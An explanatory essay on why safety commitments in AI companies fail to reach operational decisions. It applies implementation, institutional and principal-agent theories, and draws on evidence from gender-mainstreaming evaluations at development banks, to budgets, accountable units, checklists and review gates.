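# Why Organization-Wide Safety Commitments Fail to Reach Operational Decisions in AI Companies

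## What a cross-cutting safety commitment is and how it is meant to work

A cross-cutting commitment is a goal that every part of an organization has to serve, whatever its main task. Many development agencies treat gender equality this way, and many AI companies say they treat safety this way. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, counted more than 20 firms that had published principles or similar documents on AI by 2019. Google's principles included "Be built and tested for safety". A principle like that applies equally to the engineers who choose training data and the managers who set launch dates.

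Unlike most company goals, a cross-cutting commitment has no department of its own. A sales target, for example, belongs to the sales department, which has staff, a budget and a manager whose career depends on the result. The people who must act on a cross-cutting commitment have other jobs, and their managers judge them on those jobs first. The commitment also competes with others of the same kind. In an early 2018 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), aid donors said one of their main difficulties was balancing growing calls for attention to gender, rights, the environment and climate.

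The test of such a commitment is whether it changes operational decisions, which are concrete choices about a project or product, such as what to train, test, fund, delay or release. A company can sincerely hold a principle and still make hundreds of these choices without anyone mentioning the principle.

### From a principle to a decision

Suppose an AI developer adopts the principle that it will test its models for serious misuse, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers, before it releases them. The principle has to pass through six stages before it can protect anyone: a statement, a written rule, an assigned owner, resources, a decision on a real model, and a check of the result.

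Making the statement is the easy part, in which the chief executive announces the principle and the company puts it on its website. The problem is that the wording is vague. Nobody has defined "serious", and "release" may or may not include a trial with a few business customers. Schiff and colleagues observe that high-level AI principles are often open to many interpretations, which also helps to explain why everyone can agree to them.

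Next, safety and legal staff write a rule that every new model must go through a fixed set of misuse tests, and that a score above a certain level triggers extra safeguards. Principle dilution, the narrowing or weakening of a principle as people turn it into rules, targets or tasks, usually starts at this stage. In this invented example, the rule covers "new models", so the product team labels a large upgrade an update. The tests consist of multiple-choice questions on biology, because a computer can score those overnight, and after a year or so "safe" has come to mean "passes the questions". Schiff and colleagues describe a similar narrowing with fairness. A conscientious engineer finds the word in a company policy, picks a plausible statistical measure of it and applies it openly, but does not address most of what social scientists mean by discrimination. They also concede that engineers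 must settle on some measure to build anything, so some narrowing is unavoidable. It becomes dilution when a model can satisfy the rule and still do the harm the principle was meant to prevent.

The company then needs to make someone responsible for the rule. If it names nobody, it runs into what Schiff and colleagues call the "many hands" problem, in which engineers expect managers or liability officers to deal with the wider risks, while managers see their duty as good products and revenue. Naming a specialist team solves that problem but can create another, siloing, in which the commitment is confined to a team with little influence on other teams' decisions. Many technology companies have a responsible AI team that finds and reduces harms such as bias, privacy loss or unsafe output in the company's products. If product managers are free to ignore that team's reports, the team is responsible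 for the commitment but cannot make others follow it. Schiff and colleagues mention ethicists and social scientists who end up in advisory roles "without real say".

The commitment next needs resources, and a failure here is easy to miss. Suppose thorough misuse testing takes four weeks, but the testers get access to the finished model only one week before a launch date the company has already announced. The rule and its owner are still in place, but the testers run only what fits into a week.

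The company must then decide what to do with a real model that, according to tests, gives usable help with one step in producing a weapon. It could delay the launch, add safeguards, limit who gets access, or carry on as planned. The commitment works if the finding has a real chance of changing the decision. It fails if the finding arrives after the decision, if nobody who knows of it takes part in the decision, or if the executives hear it and launch anyway because a competitor released something similar the week before. Aid evaluators use the term "policy evaporation" for the gradual loss of a commitment between its adoption at the top and the work done on projects. GSDRC, a research service for development agencies, describes the term as widely used.

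Last, months after the launch, someone with no stake in it checks whether the team ran the tests, whether the safeguards held and whether anyone misused the model. A poor check only counts completed forms. Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended results. The invented company could have either gap. It might skip the tests, or it might run them all faithfully and learn nothing about misuse because the tests were bad. An early failure can also hide a later one, because a company with a sufficiently narrow rule can truthfully report full compliance.

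### Where mainstreaming comes from

Public bodies faced this problem long before AI companies did, and they responded with mainstreaming, which means building a goal into all policies and projects instead of confining it to separate programmes. Governments worldwide backed this strategy for gender equality at the UN's Fourth World Conference on Women in Beijing in 1995. In the education chapter of the programme they adopted, reprinted in UN Women's *Platform for Action*, they agreed that they should analyse the effects of their policies on women and on men before taking decisions, while the analysis could still influence them.

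Two years later, the UN Economic and Social Council's *Agreed conclusions 1997/2* (1997) gave a fuller definition. It defined gender mainstreaming as working out what any planned law, policy or programme would mean for women and for men, at every level and in every field, so that the concerns of both shape a policy from its design through to its evaluation. To put this into practice, the Council called for adequate and, if necessary, additional money and staff. It wanted the heads of UN agencies to hold senior managers accountable, recommended checklists, and preferred "institutional directives rather than discretionary guidelines". It also warned that mainstreaming did not replace targeted programmes for women or specialist gender units. It gave those units the duties of advising, developing tools, gathering information and helping with monitoring, but not the power to stop a programme.

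The European Union used its treaties to make environmental protection part of its other policies. The Single European Act, in force from July 1987, made environmental requirements a "component" of the Community's other policies. Under the Maastricht Treaty, in force from November 1993, those requirements "must be integrated" into how other policies are defined and implemented. The Treaty of Amsterdam of 1997 then moved the duty out of the environment chapter and made it a general principle of Community law. Jans (2011), in *Stop the Integration Principle?*, traces this history and credits the principle with large effects. It allowed EU institutions to pursue environmental aims through trade or procurement policy, and it gave courts a reason to interpret other law in light of those aims. But Jans also finds it unclear what the institutions have to integrate, and how strongly. The version now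 in force, Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012), is a single sentence that names no official, sum of money or procedure. Article 8 of the same treaty places a similar duty on the EU for equality between women and men. The European Commission had already committed to gender mainstreaming in 1996, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021).

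These commitments help us understand AI companies because outsiders have spent about three decades examining what became of them. Auditors and independent evaluators have read project files and interviewed staff. Donor countries also review one another's aid through an OECD committee, and every review treats gender equality and the environment as cross-cutting issues, according to the OECD's *Mainstreaming Cross-cutting Issues*.

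Unlike AI companies, aid agencies answer to governments and have no rival about to overtake them with a better product. An aid project that ignores gender also seldom ends in sudden catastrophe. But the problem is much the same in both: leaders adopt a goal, staff earn promotions by delivering something else, and the harm from neglecting the goal falls largely on people outside the organization.

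### Four ways to tie a commitment to a decision

A dedicated budget is money, staff time or computing power that an organization reserves for the commitment and protects from other uses. It affects what work has been done by the time a decision comes up. If the invented company's testers had four protected weeks and a fixed share of its chips, they would no longer compete with the next training run. A budget does not give anyone the authority to act on what the testers find.

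An accountable unit is a named person or team that must answer for whether the organization meets the commitment. This gives the unit something to lose when others ignore the commitment. The arrangement works only if the unit can influence the outcome. Someone who answers for the safety of a launch but has no say over its date or conditions serves mainly to take the blame.

A mandatory checklist is a fixed list of questions or steps that staff must complete for every project. It changes what decision-makers look at by raising the question of misuse with people who would not have thought to ask it. It takes little effort on projects of any size, but staff can fill it in without thinking. Aid agencies often use a related device called a marker, a score that staff give a project for how far it addresses a cross-cutting goal. Staff usually give the score at the design stage, so it records what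 they intend, and the project may turn out quite differently.

A review gate is a point at which a project cannot proceed until someone with authority approves it. This makes waiting the default, where otherwise a launch would go ahead unless somebody objected. The gate's effect depends largely on who the reviewer is and whether that person can refuse without serious consequences for themselves. A reviewer who reports to the head of the product and has never turned anything down adds little beyond formal approval.

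The mechanisms also depend on each other. A gate can't work without test results, which require funding, and product managers may not read the findings of even well-funded tests unless a gate requires it.

### From training to release

The way developers build a model determines where they can place a gate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process that data for weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad abilities. Post-training refines the base model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface and filters for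 harmful content, release the product, and continue to monitor and update it.

These steps overlap, and "release" covers several different acts. A company can put a model to work among its own staff, sell access to it, or publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. A rule that applies "before release" may therefore take effect after staff are already using the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that, for AI agents that plan and act on their own, the properties that create risk are not confined to separate phases, and tests before deployment are a poor guide to behaviour in use. In August 2026, OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) an effort to strengthen its safeguards across all stages of training, well before any launch.

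Large developers usually name their decision-makers in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. These policies commonly use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff summarise their test results in one report and, where a model needs safeguards, describe those in another. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designate, then makes the final decision on whether to deploy, accepts any remaining risk, and provides the resources for carrying out the framework. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group cannot delay a launch by withholding its view, because the leadership may decide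 without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices fit new Californian and European rules, refers back to the same arrangement.

Among the four mechanisms, the chief executive's office controls both the gate and the budget, and it also answers for the company's commercial results. Only the board is above it. The stage at which safeguards become compulsory can vary. OpenAI requires them before deployment for a model it rates "High" and as early as development for one it rates "Critical". It first gave a "Critical" rating in September 2026, to its model Astra, for hacking ability (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, has been able since April 2026 to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve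 the choice of reviewers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and safeguard most advanced models, especially those used only internally. Much of the evidence on why safety commitments fail therefore comes from outside these companies, and its strength varies. Controlled experiments give the best evidence of whether a mechanism causes a change, but each usually tests one mechanism in one setting, which is seldom an AI company. Evaluations and audits of public bodies cover real projects over many years. They can show fairly reliably whether staff applied a policy, but less reliably what would have happened without it. Interviews inside technology companies provide reasons and detail, but only from small numbers of people who were willing to talk. Assessments of published safety frameworks reliably show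 what companies have promised, but are weak evidence of what they do. Reports of particular decisions at AI companies are the most directly relevant evidence, but they need the most caution because they often rest on accounts from the company or its former employees, who both have an interest in how the decision is portrayed.

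## Theories of why shared commitments lose force

Four theories explain how an organization can sincerely adopt a goal and then neglect it. Political scientists have blamed the number of people who must agree before anything happens. Sociologists have blamed the credit an organization earns simply for having a policy, and economists the way employers reward their staff. Sara Longwe, a consultant on gender and development, attributed the neglect to officials protecting their own position. Because these causes differ, a remedy for one can be useless against another.

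### The arithmetic of many approvals

In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a project of the US Economic Development Administration in Oakland, California. The agency planned to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal. A private company would lease the terminal, expand its business and hire minority workers. According to O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the money was available, local leaders seemed willing and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky attributed this to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". People had to keep agreements they had already made, and a long list of participants had to approve the work.

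In *Implementation* (1973), Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 approvals that a federal project in Oakland needed. If each participant independently says yes with probability q, the chance that all n agree is qⁿ. With 70 approvals at 99% each, that is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. At 95% each, it is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%, and just 14 approvals are enough to bring the chance of success below one half. A project can therefore fail even though every participant is almost certain to support it.

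Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that this calculation was too pessimistic, because officials who meet a refusal can ask again and one person's agreement makes the next person's more likely. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, describes Bowen's step as relaxing the assumption that the approvals are independent. Allowing one more try after each refusal, at the same odds, raises the chance of each approval from 95% to 99.75% and the chance of getting all 70 from 3% to 84%. Bundling the 70 approvals into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, gives an overall chance of 60%. If the first ten participants each have a 95% chance of agreeing, and their agreement raises the chance for each of the other 60 to 99.9%, the overall chance is 56%.

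Another of Bowen's tactics was to shrink the policy so that it needs less agreement. This may not help a safety commitment, because a team that gets its rule adopted by asking for less has weakened the principle.

Alexander objected that the paradox depends on its assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how organizations carry out policies. The figures of 49% and 3% therefore illustrate how quickly small doubts multiply, but they don't indicate how often real commitments fail.

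In an AI company, whether a safety commitment holds depends heavily on which side needs the approvals. If the safety testers need the model team to hand over a model early, the computing managers to free up chips, and the lawyers to clear some dangerous test material, each request is a chance for the commitment to fail. A review gate reverses the burden by requiring someone's agreement before launch. But Bowen's point about persistence applies to product managers too. If a reviewer would turn down a risky launch nine times out of ten, and a manager submits it five times with small changes, the chance that the reviewer refuses every time is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

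### Credit for having a policy

Pressman and Wildavsky assumed that the people in Oakland wanted the hangar. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations often adopt rules and departments because courts, investors, governments and the public regard them as signs of a properly run organization. The usual explanation had been that they help coordinate the work. A company puts up No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. It commissions economic forecasts that reassure investors, "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". If the company's plans then fail, its managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. Meyer and Rowan put safety departments in the same category, because companies treat them as valuable whether or not they measurably contribute to what the company produces.

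Rules are general and the work is full of special cases, so following a rule to the letter takes time and money. Outsiders may also make conflicting demands. Close inspection would mainly produce a public record of the organization's failures, so managers tend to let the work depart from the rules. They delegate to professionals, keep goals vague, collect little information on results and turn inspection into a formality. As Meyer and Rowan put it, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Trustees and government agencies go along with this because they too find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect.

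Meyer and Rowan did not think this was fraud. Staff who believe in the official goal often put great effort in behind the scenes to make things work, and Meyer and Rowan declined to judge whether such organizations do better or worse overall. Their article supports its argument with examples and proposes studies that might test it. A later study, *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), supports part of the argument and complicates the rest. It drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies, and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. An outsider who finds a gap therefore can't infer from it that the leaders were insincere.

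Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, observe that organizations face growing pressure to bring their practices into line with their policies. They distinguish policy–practice decoupling, in which staff ignore the policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which staff follow it without getting the intended result. Closer scrutiny can reduce the first without reducing the second, and can worsen the second if staff focus on whatever the inspectors check.

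### Measured work and unmeasured work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a similar result in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), but they assumed that the employer sincerely wants both kinds of work. Their opening example is schoolteachers. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' scores in basic skills, they may stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing, which the tests do not cover. Critics of such schemes argued that a fixed salary would be better than a bonus for only part of the job, and Holmström and Milgrom showed when this is true.

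In an AI company version of the model, an engineer spends P hours a week on product work and S hours on safety work. The employer values both, and the result is worthless if S is zero. But the employer can measure only the product work, for which it pays a bonus of b per hour on top of a fixed salary. An hour of safety work is as tiring as an hour of product work, so the engineer's burden depends only on total hours. Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people will willingly do some work without a bonus.

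Put that amount at 40 hours, and let the cost of working more or less than that be (P + S − 40)²/2. The engineer then chooses P and S to make

b × P − (P + S − 40)²/2

as large as possible. With no bonus, any division of the 40 hours suits the engineer equally well, so if the employer asks for 20 hours of each, it gets them. Now introduce a bonus of 5. The engineer adds hours until one more costs as much as it earns, which happens at 45. Every one of those hours goes to product work, because a safety hour is just as tiring and earns nothing. Even a bonus of 1 would produce 41 hours of product work and no safety work. The employer pays more, sees the measured output rise, and loses what it could not measure. In this model the best contract has no bonus at all, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

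Real engineers don't drop safety work completely at the first bonus. The sudden collapse comes from the assumption that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. Holmström and Milgrom also give a more general rule, which for a worker indifferent to risk comes to

best bonus = V_P − d × V_S

Here V_P and V_S are the values to the employer of one more hour of product work and safety work, and d is the number of safety hours that each extra product hour displaces. If a product hour is worth 10, a safety hour is worth 15, and d is 0.6, the best bonus is 1. An employer who considered only product work would pay 10. If a safety hour is worth 20 instead, the best bonus is −2, so the employer should slightly discourage product work. Raising the bonus above the best level increases product hours, and each added hour displaces d safety hours.

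The model's prediction therefore depends on the sign of d. Some safety work makes product work easier, in which case d is negative and a product bonus helps both. For example, engineers who study why an AI system gives false answers may improve both the product and its safety. The model predicts neglect for safety work that takes time from product work without making it easier, such as a month of misuse tests just before a launch.

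Holmström and Milgrom cite fast-food restaurants as supporting evidence. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical chain-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The model can explain this difference, because a franchisee shares in the restaurant's long-term value, while a hired manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant run down. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since chains may have had other reasons for paying their managers that way.

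Besides changing the bonus, an employer can restrict the competing activity, which in the model is most worthwhile where performance is hard to measure. On this view, rigid bureaucratic rules can be a sensible response to work that nobody knows how to reward. The employer can also redesign jobs. In the model, it should make one person responsible for each task, and give the hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and the easy-to-measure tasks to another. It can then pay strong bonuses for the measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest.

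This advice is hard to reconcile with mainstreaming, which makes everyone responsible for the goal. But Holmström and Milgrom admit that an employer can't always separate the tasks, because a worker may always be able to work faster by taking less care. A company can give misuse testing to a separate team, but not the care an engineer takes in choosing training data.

### Resistance inside the organization

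These theories can explain why a commitment loses force even when nobody opposes it, but Longwe (1997), in *The evaporation of gender policies in the patriarchal cooking pot*, gives opposition the central role. Longwe compares a typical development agency to a cooking pot in which gender policies evaporate, an image behind the term "policy evaporation", which evaluators now use. In Longwe's account, the officials who must carry out these policies are among those who stand to lose by them, because the policies threaten the agency's own tradition of male authority and its comfortable, "brotherly" relations with the governments that receive its aid.

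In an earlier article, Longwe collected seven arguments that agencies and governments use against gender policies, and suggested a reply to each. Some opponents call women's equality unnecessary, a Western imposition, or something women themselves don't want. Others say it is not a development issue, or that agencies should work within existing systems. These are all arguments about whether the agency should pursue the goal, not about whether staff have the skill or time to do so. If Longwe is right, training courses and better manuals will do little, because staff already understand what the policy requires.

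The theory also predicts that a commitment will evaporate fastest where it threatens somebody's power. A bank may readily add girls' toilets to a school project but resist a change in who owns farmland. In an AI company, a rule that could delay the flagship model by three months would evaporate faster than a rule about labelling AI-generated images, which threatens hardly anyone, because the delay would threaten the plans of the company's most senior people.

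This account is hard to disprove, which is a weakness. An engineer who calls a misuse test useless may be defending the launch date, but may also be right about the test. Someone who counts every objection as resistance will always find plenty of resistance and will miss the objections that could have improved the policy. Longwe aimed to explain a process and did not measure how common it was, so the theory needs evidence about which commitments fail and who gained from the failure.

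### Predictions for budgets, units, checklists and gates

None of these authors wrote about AI companies, but their arguments have fairly clear consequences for each of the four mechanisms.

| Theory | Dedicated budget | Accountable unit | Mandatory checklist | Review gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many approvals (Pressman and Wildavsky) | Helps, because testers no longer have to ask other teams for staff or chips | Helps if it can act without others' consent | Hurts if each item needs another team's agreement | Helps if the launch must pass it, and hurts if the safety work must |
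| Credit for the policy (Meyer and Rowan) | May buy visible activity with little effect on projects | May exist mainly to reassure outsiders | Staff fill it in and nobody looks at results | Becomes a routine signature unless someone inspects outcomes |
| Competing tasks (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Helps if it pays for people who earn nothing from product work | Helps if it alone owns the task | Secures what the list can record, possibly at the cost of what it cannot | Helps, because product staff gain nothing until the safety work is done |
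| Internal resistance (Longwe) | Opponents cut it or divert it | Opponents isolate it unless it has power over them | Opponents comply on paper | Helps only if opponents do not choose the reviewer |

The theories disagree most sharply about whether a separate unit should be accountable for safety. Holmström and Milgrom recommend a separate owner for work that is hard to measure. Meyer and Rowan see a separate department as what an organization would create if it wanted to look responsible without changing the rest of its work. The two views are compatible if the unit does the testing and somebody else is obliged to act on the findings. A company that only creates the unit has followed half of Holmström and Milgrom's advice, because its product staff still gain by ignoring the findings.

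The theories also differ on checklists. Holmström and Milgrom argue that a fixed requirement can usefully replace a reward when performance is hard to measure. Bromley and Powell's distinction suggests a limit. A more precise checklist makes it easier to verify that staff took the specified steps, but it gives them less room to depart from the list when it misses the real danger. Checklists should therefore work better for harms that people already understand well, such as leaks of customers' personal data, than for risks from an ability that no earlier AI model had.

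One could tell the theories apart by changing one thing at a time. If neglect ends when a company cuts the signatures its testers need from six to two, the approval chain was the cause. If it ends when managers' bonuses no longer depend on launch dates, the economists were right. Improvement only after outsiders start checking results would support Meyer and Rowan, while improvement only after particular managers leave would support Longwe. Companies usually change several things at once, which is one reason controlled studies of single mechanisms are valuable.

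### From a development bank to an AI company

A development bank lends money to governments for projects such as roads, dams and schools, and is supposed to consider women and the environment in every loan. Whether its experience applies to a company that trains AI models depends on which of these theories best explains the bank's failures.

A bank's projects are spread over many countries, and each needs the cooperation of a borrowing government, its ministries and its contractors. A large AI company has far fewer major releases, and it carries out most of its decisions with its own staff on computers it owns or rents. Its approval chain should therefore be shorter, and its commitments less likely to fail. A single check before the release of a flagship model can also protect everyone who uses it. The advantage is smaller for choices made during training, because engineers make many that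 are too minor for anyone to review but can together shape how the model behaves.

Bowen's remedy of asking again takes time that a fast AI release schedule doesn't allow. A road may take years to go from first proposal to construction, so a gender specialist who misses one draft can comment on the next. Misuse testers who get a model a week before its launch have no later draft to comment on. AI products are easier to correct after launch than a finished dam, since a company can add a filter to a chatbot or withdraw it, but the company can't recall a model whose weights others have already downloaded.

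Commercial rivalry also makes failure more likely. It raises the reward for product work, and so raises b in the economists' model, and it gives leaders a reason to weaken any promise to pause that their competitors have not made. Development banks face less of this pressure. Their borrowers can sometimes turn to another lender, but a bank seldom risks losing its whole business by spending an extra month on an environmental study.

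Meyer and Rowan placed organizations on a scale by how easily outsiders can judge their results. Producers whose customers can easily judge the output are at one end, and they have to keep their formal rules close to their actual work. Schools and government bureaucracies are nearer the other end, where people judge an organization by its procedures instead. An AI company belongs at both ends because its customers can tell within minutes whether the model writes working code, but have almost no way of telling whether it would help a stranger build a weapon. Competition therefore pushes the company to make a product that works, but people still judge the product's safety by appearances. Meyer and Rowan added that an organization's place on the scale can change, so better outside testing could bring safety closer to the end where results count.

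Authority is more concentrated in an AI company. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive makes the final decision on deployment, subject to the board. This is a great advantage for a commitment the chief executive cares about, because one instruction can settle what a bank would have to negotiate with several ministries. But one change of mind can undo the commitment everywhere. Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic also applies to one leader's repeated decisions. If a leader has a 95% chance of upholding a safety rule at each launch, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 20 launches is 64%. One lapse in 20 would be a good record for most of a bank's goals, but a single lapse could defeat the purpose of a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

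Lastly, the organizations differ in what they can measure. A bank can count the women who received land titles, though it may have to wait years for the figure. An AI company can run the same misuse test on every version of a model overnight, so an auditor with access can quickly establish whether staff followed the policy. It is much harder to tell whether the policy prevents harm. AI-assisted biological attacks would be so rare that a company with poor safeguards might go years without one and conclude that its tests work. An AI company therefore has less excuse than a bank for not following its own policy, but it is more likely to follow a policy that doesn't work.

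Findings from development agencies are most useful to AI companies where they concern the staff's own incentives and attention. If project officers fill in a gender form after settling the design, because their managers judge them on how much they lend, an AI company with launch bonuses should expect something similar. A gender component that failed because a borrowing government refused to pass a law has little bearing on a company that needs no such law. Failure rates do not carry over from one setting to the other, because they depend on speed, rivalry and authority, which are where the two settings differ most.

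## Independent evaluations of gender mainstreaming

Evaluators have examined aid agencies' work on gender equality since the early 1990s, and four development banks published new evaluations in 2024 and 2025. These evaluations show how staff can honour a commitment on paper in almost every project yet do little to carry it out in many of them.

### How evaluation offices work

Most development banks have an evaluation office that makes no loans and usually reports to the bank's board rather than to the managers whose work it judges. The Asian Development Bank's evaluation office produced *ADB's Support for Accelerating Progress in Gender Equality* (2024). The evaluation team reviewed project documents and country strategies, surveyed staff, and visited Mongolia, Nepal, the Philippines, Solomon Islands and Tajikistan.

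In the survey, 40% of respondents had neither read nor heard of the bank's official 1998 gender policy, up from 31% in 2017.

The World Bank (2024) report drew on interviews and group discussions with more than 500 people and found that staff did not agree on what counted as a result. Some meant better procedures, some meant more projects with a gender label, and others meant smaller gaps between women and men. According to the report, this made it difficult to draw strong general conclusions about the bank's impact.

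Evaluators can also recommend changes without getting the result they wanted. After a critical evaluation in 2017, the Asian Development Bank promised several actions and completed them all by 2020. The 2024 evaluation team still found that gender work in many projects was shallow.

### Twenty-six evaluations before 2011

The African Development Bank, which had never evaluated its own gender work, commissioned *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd, 2011), a review of evaluations of other organizations' gender work. Risby and Todd collected about 100 evaluations from 1990 to 2010 and kept the 26 that dealt specifically with gender across a whole agency or theme, excluding reviews that managers had carried out themselves. They derived four conditions for success from the UN's definition of mainstreaming: committed leaders, enough money and staff, suitable procedures, and incentives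 backed by accountability. They then coded each evaluation for evidence on these conditions.

All 26 evaluations discussed leadership and generally judged it weak or inconsistent. Senior managers gave gender equality attention and money in the years around the Beijing conference of 1995, but by the end of the decade many had moved on to other goals. Sixteen evaluations blamed competing priorities, and one summed up the common view among staff: "When you have 50 priorities, you have none." The World Food Programme began with what its evaluators called extraordinary leadership on women's empowerment, but later disbanded its gender unit.

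Three World Bank evaluations, from 1995, 2005 and 2010, reported almost identical failures of accountability. The bank set out an elaborate system for holding staff accountable in its 2001 gender strategy but never put it into practice. Britain's Department for International Development made all staff responsible for gender mainstreaming in principle, but its evaluators found that nobody was held accountable for it.

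Twenty evaluations stressed incentives. At UNICEF, evaluators interviewed 94 people who were not official gender contacts, and only two had gender equality among their key assignments. Trainers in Kenya thought it unrealistic to expect district road engineers to promote gender equality, because the engineers' performance contracts covered road quality. This fits the economists' prediction that measured work crowds out unmeasured work. But Risby and Todd caution against treating incentives as a proven remedy, since no agency in their sample had a complete incentive system to evaluate.

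Few agencies could say how much they spent on gender mainstreaming, so evaluators inferred shortages from signs such as low staffing and a lack of training. The European Commission cut its main fund for gender mainstreaming just as its programme of action was due to start. Specialist posts were also scarce, and in May 2009 the World Bank had 16 staff formally assigned to gender, compared with 267 assigned to the environment.

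Training was mostly too general or reached the wrong people. In three large British country offices, no one could remember receiving any. At the World Bank, junior staff and consultants attended while senior managers often stayed away. The European Commission did better in Madagascar in 2000 with a five-day course for its project managers. The organizers first studied what the participants needed, adapted the material to local projects, and held more training in 2002.

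The 26 evaluations provide limited evidence because several agencies appear more than once and most evaluators had so little data on results that they wrote mainly about procedures. The synthesis also includes hardly any successful agencies for comparison, so it shows what the struggling ones had in common but not that better leadership or incentives would have been enough for them to succeed.

### Four development banks in 2024 and 2025

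The newer evaluations describe banks that had fixed part of the problem, because staff now considered gender in nearly every project. The Asian Development Bank has used a marker since 2001. At the design stage, staff place each project in one of four categories:

- "Gender equity theme" means that the project's main outcome is greater equality.
- "Effective gender mainstreaming" means that most of its outputs, the things it delivers, include a gender measure.
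- "Some gender elements" means that fewer than half of them do.
- "No gender elements" means that none do.

The World Bank has a simpler yes-or-no tag. Its evaluators instead scored projects on their own index, which runs up to 100, and treated any project scoring above 15 as relevant to gender. The Center for Global Development, a research organization, compared the banks' evaluations in November 2025 and provides the longest series for the Asian Development Bank.

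| Projects counted | Earlier share | Share in 2023 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Development Bank, any gender element | 49% (2012) | 99% | Center for Global Development |
| Asian Development Bank, government projects in the two highest categories | 36% (2016) | 94% | Asian Development Bank |
| Asian Development Bank, private-sector projects in the two highest categories | 13% (2016) | 100% | Asian Development Bank |
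| World Bank, index score above 15 | 44% (2012) | 93% | World Bank |
| World Bank, index score above 25 | 13% (2012) | 39% | World Bank |
| World Bank, index score above 55 | 2% (2012) | 3% | World Bank |

The rise at the World Bank probably reflects more than relabeling, because the evaluators measured it themselves. More designs took account of inequalities, added activities for women and included ways of measuring them. But the increase was mainly in weaker projects, with the share scoring between 20 and 25 growing from 5% to 27%, while the strongest projects hardly became more common.

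The bank's management objected that the evaluators had concentrated on the two ends of the scale, and the figures partly support this. By subtraction, the share of projects scoring between 25 and 55 rose from 11% to 36%, as large an increase as the one in the low band. The typical project improved, but ambitious projects, mostly those devoted to gender equality or with a major gender component, remained rare.

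Evaluators at the Asian Development Bank reviewed 105 government projects that staff had rated as effective gender mainstreaming, and judged 78 of them (74%) to be "low", typically because the gender activities had little impact or seemed like add-ons. The most common fault was counting inputs, such as the number of women on a training course, without assessing the quality of the course. Among gender equity theme projects, only 10% clearly linked the gap they described to the actions they proposed. The evaluators held these theme projects to a demanding standard, which included tackling the root causes of inequality, and a bank might reasonably not expect that of every loan. The 74% is more worrying because many of those projects failed much simpler tests.

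In 2023, 44% of the operations approved by the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances projects for poor rural people, had gender equality and women's empowerment among their objectives. UNEG, a network of UN evaluation offices, reports that IFAD achieved results in women's and men's economic empowerment, but that its projects do not usually assess whether they have helped share work and benefits more fairly.

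The European Investment Bank, the EU's own lender, adopted its first gender action plan in 2016 and a marker only in 2021. Its evaluators found real progress, particularly outside the EU, according to the Center for Global Development. They also found the bank's gender resources scattered across many sectors and themes, as EBRD's *Evaluation insights on International Financial Institutions' support to gender mainstreaming* (2025) reports. (The EBRD, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, is a separate lender.)

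### How a marker turns into a target

A gender marker starts as an aid to project design. To choose a category, an officer preparing an irrigation loan has to find out whether women farm the land and who will get the water, and the answers may change the plan.

In 2008 the Asian Development Bank set a target that 40% of its projects should mainstream gender. For 2019 to 2024 it aimed to have 55% in the two highest gender categories. The board could use the categories to judge the bank, and managers could use them to judge departments. This gave project officers a reason to care about a project's category apart from its use in describing the design.

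When the Asian Development Bank's evaluators surveyed staff, two-thirds said that meeting the board's expectations about categories was an important motive for their gender work, and just as many cited following the guidelines and getting projects approved. One staff member described pressure from managers to claim effective gender mainstreaming even where the project was unlikely to achieve it. A gender specialist reported seeing officers add components that made little sense, solely to reach the highest category.

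When nearly every project passes, managers can no longer use a gender marker to find the good ones. The World Bank's gender tag was not especially strict to begin with, and it became easier to get as the targets rose. By 2023 almost every project had the tag, including projects that scored barely above zero on the evaluators' index.

This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. Most of the Asian Development Bank's projects barely met the rules for their category.

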